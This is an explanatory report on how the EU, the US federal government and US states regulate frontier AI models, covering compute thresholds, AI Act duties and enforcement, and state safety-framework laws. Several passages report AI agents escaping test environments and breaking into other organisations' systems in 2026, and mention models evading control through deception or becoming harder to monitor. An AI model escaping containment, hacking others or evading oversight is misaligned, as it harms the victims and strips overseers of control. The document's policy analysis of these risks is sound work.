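# How the United States, the European Union and other countries regulate frontier AI

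## What frontier AI regulation is and how the US and Europe parted

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, executive orders and agreements through which governments oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is a small part of AI law, most of which concerns particular uses, such as scoring loan applicants or sorting CVs. Frontier rules apply to the company that develops the underlying model, before anyone knows all the ways it will be used. The European Union has such rules in a statute, the AI Act. In the United States, an executive order by President Joe Biden required developers to report to the federal government from October 2023 until January 2025. The country now relies on state laws, voluntary agreements and national-security powers.

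### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change from year to year. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, reserves the term for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. The paper warns that any binding law would need a much more precise definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still defines the term by capability, without a fixed number, and includes the agents and robots that companies build on such models. A definition this flexible works badly in a statute, because a company has to know before it starts training a model whether the law will apply, and a court needs a fact that it can check.

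Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Chips are rated by speed, so the compute they supply also depends on how long they run. One Nvidia A100 chip, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). To reach 10²⁵ operations in ten weeks, a developer would need roughly 5,300 such chips running at full speed, and more in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

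A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model warrants extra duties. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and Biden set his at 10²⁶. This tenfold difference equals only about twenty months of growth at the rate Heim and Koessler reported, which was about fourfold a year for the compute used to train the largest models.

The argument for using training compute starts from scaling laws, the regular pattern researchers have measured in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to come with greater capability. Heim and Koessler argue that greater capability increases risk because people can use some abilities, such as automated hacking, to cause harm, and because more people will depend on a capable model when it fails. A developer can also estimate compute before training and calculate it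 before release, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms.

Compute predicts a model's capability only roughly, and its risk even less well. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Further training after the main run also complicates the count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this later work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in the original compute would, though in the models of that period it usually used about 1 per cent of the main run's compute. A recital of the AI Act counts this work towards the total, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because developers repeat it many times on the same model and would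 have to measure again each time.

A newer objection is that a count of training operations misses the capability a model gains after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a finished model becomes more capable when it reasons for longer, when it generates many answers to choose from, or when a company connects it to tools and memory. Ansari still keeps the threshold as a first screen. This is close to the role Heim and Koessler gave it in 2024, in which the threshold determines which models regulators should examine, and tests of those models determine what the developer has to do. The objection is stronger against a law that relies on the threshold alone.

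Outsiders also have trouble establishing which models are above the threshold. In *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute) in mid-2025. It thought another 22 were below but could not confidently rule them out. Where developers had published too little, Epoch's researchers inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They placed only xAI's Grok-3 and, as a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above 10²⁶.

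Those figures are now well over a year old, and the number of models was expected to rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. It also estimates that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest one in existence would catch about 15 new models a year, with wide uncertainty but no clear upward trend. A fixed threshold is easier for companies to plan around, but unless it is revised, a rule meant for a few exceptional models will come to cover a large part of the industry.

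### Three separate questions

When people argue over whether a government "regulates" frontier AI, they may be asking whether it imposes binding duties on developers, whether it can stop a particular model, or whether it aims to slow development as a whole. One of these can be true without the others.

A binding duty is something a developer must do or face a penalty, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents. Such a duty doesn't necessarily give the government any say over release, so a company that has filed every report may still be free to publish a model that officials think is dangerous. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals from the Leadership Now Project, an American business leaders' group, for mandatory incident reporting and, separately, for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically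 risky models. Listing them separately suggests that the group doesn't think a reporting duty includes the authority to halt deployment.

The power to stop a model can apply before or after its release. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before release, as a drug company does. Under a market-surveillance system, the developer releases the model on its own responsibility, and the authority can intervene if something is wrong. The EU has market-surveillance powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

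President Donald Trump's administration has disclaimed licensing. In June 2026 it issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), inviting developers to give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This limits only how officials may use that section. They keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls the government turned to that same month, so they can still restrict a particular model without a licensing system.

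Slowing AI development as a whole would take a different kind of policy, such as a cap on training compute or a pause that applied to every developer. A testing duty may delay a release by some weeks even if that is not its purpose, and a government may accept the delay while it spends public money to make the industry grow faster. The European Commission's page on the *AI Act* gives trustworthy AI as the aim of the rules and places them in a package with measures to increase investment and uptake. Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives security and "dominance across many domains" as the aim of American leadership in AI. Governments have reasons to phrase their aims attractively, but neither document states a wish for slower progress.

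### The parting, 2023–2025

The US and European approaches to regulating frontier AI were closer at first than they are now. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents authority over private industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models".

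That term covered broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

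Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the parameters that make up the trained model), how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, since Biden evidently thought such models could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster had a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to complete a 10²⁶ training run in under twelve days.

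The reporting section was meant to inform the government about what companies were building and how well they guarded it. It did not allow the Secretary to refuse or delay a release. Biden presented the order as a way for the United States to lead in AI, so of the three questions, he answered yes to binding duties and no to the other two. The duty to report planned training applied to companies early, but few finished models can have crossed the threshold while it was in force. Grok-3, the only model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ with high confidence, came out in February 2025, after the order was revoked.

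The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties arrived in stages, and those for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The provider then has to evaluate the model and reduce the risk, among other duties. For a few months in 2024, the United States and the EU had similar rules. Both used training compute as a filter and expected the largest developers to tell a public authority about their models and the tests on them. The EU asked for more, and its rules were harder to reverse, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree to any change in the Act. The US rules rested on an executive order, which a new president can cancel alone.

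Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed another order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The federal reporting duty ended with no replacement. Some of Biden's tasks for federal agencies returned in similar form in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, though the new oversight of models was voluntary.

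The disagreement entered public diplomacy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The first summit in the series, which the British government hosted in November 2023, had "safety" in its title. In a speech reported by GZERO Media in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), Vice President JD Vance told the assembled leaders that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". VOA, the US government's broadcaster, also quoted him crediting America's lead to "an open regulatory environment" that had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to contain AI's risks.

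More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit pledging to promote access to AI, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The United Kingdom also declined, even though it had begun the series of summits with a meeting on safety. Its refusal is a reason not to treat the signatures as votes for or against regulation, as is the fact that the statement was not binding.

In early December 2026 the EU is enforcing its rules on model developers. Its AI Office sent them the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A July amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but model developers' duties already apply. The United States still has no comprehensive federal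 AI statute, and states are legislating in its absence (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one of the two sponsors of a House bill on frontier models is rewriting it before the new Congress meets in January.

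## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act places its duties for AI models on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU, wherever that company is based. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to document the model and have a policy on copyright. The Act uses this term for a model that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model that generates text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Models with systemic risk come under stricter rules.

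### How a model comes under the stricter rules

The Act treats a risk as systemic only if it meets three conditions. It must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, trouble controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

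Article 51, in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities on a par with those of the most advanced models of the time. The law presumes that any model above the 10²⁵ threshold has them. The Commission can also designate a model it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute.

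Designation lets the Commission apply the rules to models below the threshold. According to its 2024 guide, a less advanced model could still be dangerous because very many people use it or because of its scaffolding, the software and tools that a company puts around it. Designation partly addresses Ansari's complaint that a count of training operations misses capabilities that a model gains later, though the Commission has to notice the model first.

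Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so many will have to notify the Commission before training has finished. In the notification, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

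If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate its model as posing systemic risk once it finds out. Finding out may take some time if the company keeps its training compute secret.

The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It would do so by a delegated act, without reopening the whole statute. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The consolidated text still has the original figure.

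### What providers have to do

Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. They must tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for those companies to meet their own legal duties. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when a rights holder has opted out of text and data mining. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

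Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for officials or for other companies if they publish the weights and related information. They still have to follow the copyright rules and publish the training summary, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (EU Reporter, 2025), while providers of newer models had to comply from the start.

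Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the article, which gives the original wording, the provider has to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
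- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The security duty matters because a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards.

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough, how much risk a provider may leave in place or how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Act leaves these details to codes of practice and, later, to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means officials treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A code carries less legal weight, but providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. Providers that use neither must show the Commission that they have other adequate means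 of complying.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies most of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its much longer chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

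A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a safety framework, a standing plan for finding and limiting the severe risks of its models. The framework divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model could do. The company explains which levels of risk it would accept and what safeguards it would add as its models approached the next tier, and estimates when that might happen. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks its models may pose, such as those to fundamental rights.

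The company then applies the plan to each model. It tests the model, works out how it could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its tiers. It has to leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities that users later discover. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify the decision to the AI Office.

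The company includes that justification for going ahead in a model report, which also describes the model, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but doesn't have to approve it before release. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one first. Signatories have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

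Companies that sign the Code also agree to have independent evaluators test a model, unless they can show that it is about as safe as one already assessed or have searched for qualified evaluators without success. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act itself. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but doesn't mention outside evaluators. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough tests by its own staff are enough, and the Commission would have to show why they aren't.

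For incident reports, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that run from when the company learns of the model's involvement. Signatories must make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission said in a statement about its enforcement powers that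 most relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code, including Meta, are still bound by Article 55. They lack an agreed way to show compliance, and they may face a larger fine if they break the rules, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can do

During the first year the duties applied, the Commission couldn't investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The AI Office spent that year discussing with companies how they were assessing and reducing risk, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

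The AI Omnibus, the July amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not the duties of model providers or the Commission's powers over them. The later of the two new start dates, in August 2028, applies only to high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent.

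The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). National authorities still supervise most AI systems, which are the products that companies build with models. But under the Omnibus, the AI Office now supervises systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, and systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.

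The Commission's mildest formal power over model providers is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents that providers have to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may talk to the company first but doesn't have to. A legal note on Mondaq points out that companies can ignore an informal request about an AI system without penalty. Providers can be fined for not answering a request about a model.

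If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can require access through an API, which lets other software use the model, or through other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

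This access used to depend on the companies' goodwill. Before the powers took effect, the American radio station KFGO reported a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had offered access, but that talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for him to speculate about it. The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses. But Articles 91 to 93 don't allow officials to enter a model developer's premises. According to Mondaq, the AI Office does have that power over the AI systems it supervises, and this may let it inspect a company that builds a chatbot on its own model.

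Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures from a provider. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this provision omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, on the sole condition that the step is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article oddly requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a better safeguard but not before it can request the model's withdrawal. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU institutions have to act proportionately.

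The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request for these measures. A company can also avoid a dispute by offering commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding.

A restriction under Article 93 applies to the European market. It wouldn't prevent a developer from training the next model or using the withdrawn one internally, and would do little about an open model whose weights people had already downloaded. These limits would matter if the danger came from a model in testing, as it did in the incidents of summer 2026.

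Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds for a fine are breaking the relevant rules, mishandling a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The relevant rules include Article 55, so the Commission can fine a provider for a safety failure even where Article 93 gives it no direct way to order a remedy.

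The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover, and the EU's data protection law allows up to 4 per cent. The AI Act's central enforcement is nonetheless an advantage, according to the article, because 27 national authorities share responsibility for data protection and some have been slow. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

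### The first requests and the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had left their testing environment and joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its powers, its officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before the news became public (Foo, 2026).

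*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the AI Office's first formal requests on 26 August, which fits the date of 24 August but not the 29 August date that Mondaq gives. Developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission didn't name, received questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data because they hadn't published the required summary or joined the AI Office's informal dialogues.

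In its security questions, the Commission asked how companies prevent people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. It also asked how much access outside evaluators receive and what companies do with their recommendations. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

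By then the Commission was also looking at the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cited but could not verify. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies further specific questions on 6 November. She said they had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing.

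The November questions concern how many incidents there were, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No public report up to early December 2026 records a fine, or the restriction or withdrawal of any model, under these rules.

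A case against either company would face a legal obstacle because the incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who take this to mean that the Act doesn't cover testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as raising the question of whether it does.

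The Commission has several replies. The exclusion covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so it doesn't help a company that was testing a model it already sold. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, also supports applying the relevant duties to models with systemic risk at all times. It exempts purely internal uses that don't affect people's rights, but that description is hard to apply to breaking into another organisation's systems. Bloomberg's sources also mention the argument that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

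These arguments seem stronger than the blanket claim that the Act excludes testing. But recitals don't bind a court, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the lawyers win, the Commission could do little about a developer's newest models until they are released, even though the summer's incidents happened during testing.

Even without this dispute, a fine would probably take time. Lawfare regards the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and took almost two years to fine it, the first fine under that law. The Commission has also used the law against generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images that people had made with xAI's Grok, Help Net Security reported.

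### Whether the Commission can check what companies tell it

The AI Act relies heavily on what developers declare about themselves. A company calculates its own training compute, notifies the Commission, chooses most of the tests, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its own accidents. In November, organisations including The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected to this in an open letter to the EU's leaders, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's newsletter, they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, and the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

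Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon support them. She described companies that sometimes didn't know about problems themselves, whereas the usual worry about self-reporting is that companies will hide them. Fines for misleading answers can discourage dishonesty, but they don't help a company notice what its agents have done. Better internal monitoring might help, and so might evaluators who don't depend on the company for information.

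The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to a report in July. A year earlier, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10²⁵ operations. That is about one person per model, although some of those models may not have been on sale in Europe and the number of models has probably grown since. Testing whether a single frontier model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons takes specialists in each field. An office this size can examine a few models closely or read the reports on all of them, but it can hardly do both.

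The Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can issue formal alerts that lead to the designation or evaluation of a model, and its members can evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. However, the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, and its members are advisers rather than full-time inspectors.

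The AI Office can also get information from people the developer doesn't control. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain if it believes the provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. Such a company may notice dangerous behaviour in use before the AI Office does, but it is less likely to know what happened in the developer's tests.

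The Commission calls compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal powers only when dialogue proves insufficient. This suits an office with few staff, since a company may explain its methods more freely in a technical conversation than through lawyers. But the dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they have led any company to change a test, add a safeguard or delay a release.

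Self-reporting isn't unusual in product regulation, and it can work if inspectors sometimes check the product themselves. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate models itself. Public reports up to early December mention no such evaluation, so the Commission has yet to show that it can test a frontier model independently and act on what it finds.

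## US state laws and the contest over a federal standard

State laws are the nearest US equivalents to the AI Act's duties for frontier models. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but none allows officials to block a release on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous. Since 2025 the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to displace state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a bill to do so.

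California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later, though some of the Illinois duties do not begin until 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
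| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

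### Which developers and risks the laws cover

The three states define their terms in nearly identical words. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material changes the developer makes after the original training run. Companies that only use someone else's model, or build applications on it, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

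Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This definition includes a small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company but not a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells little, however capable its model is.

California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's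 threshold by delegated act.

The states cover a narrower set of dangers than the EU does. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
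- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover large-scale discrimination or disinformation, which the European Commission gives as examples of systemic risk. It also does not cover the risk from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

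### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer has to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The statutes list ten topics for the framework to cover, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators.

The state statutes also address the risk from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Because the statutes mention internal use explicitly, they avoid much of the dispute among European lawyers over whether the AI Act covers a model before its release.

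The states let each company choose its own limits on risk, rather than setting a maximum themselves, and can fine the company for breaking those limits. This makes a voluntary promise legally enforceable, but a company that promises more also has more ways to break the law. A company can relax its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic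 risk, although a company has a defence if it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

New York's law was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 only after legislators accepted a rewrite based on California's law, City & State New York (2025) reported. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It cut the maximum penalties, originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, to a tenth of those amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

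New York did keep some features that California lacks. Its new office can write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the duties may grow without another vote in the legislature. The companies pay for the office in proportional shares. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, a requirement Illinois has copied. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts but doesn't cover the model's safety, so filing one is closer to registering a business than to applying for a licence.

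### Incident reports and whistleblowers

New York's 72-hour deadline was a concession to the legislature. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with reports required only for confirmed incidents. In the final version, the 72 hours can start as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

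Few events qualify as a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. It also covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or losing control of a model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

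An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would probably meet only the last of these conditions, unless it hurt someone or caused damage on an enormous scale. Whether OpenAI had to report it would then depend on whether the agents had deceived the company. A company could apparently lose control of its agents, learn that they had broken into another company's systems, and still not have to report it to California. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline, but this doesn't close the gap because both states use the same definition as California.

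The public will learn little from the reports developers do file. All three states exempt these reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, which may begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

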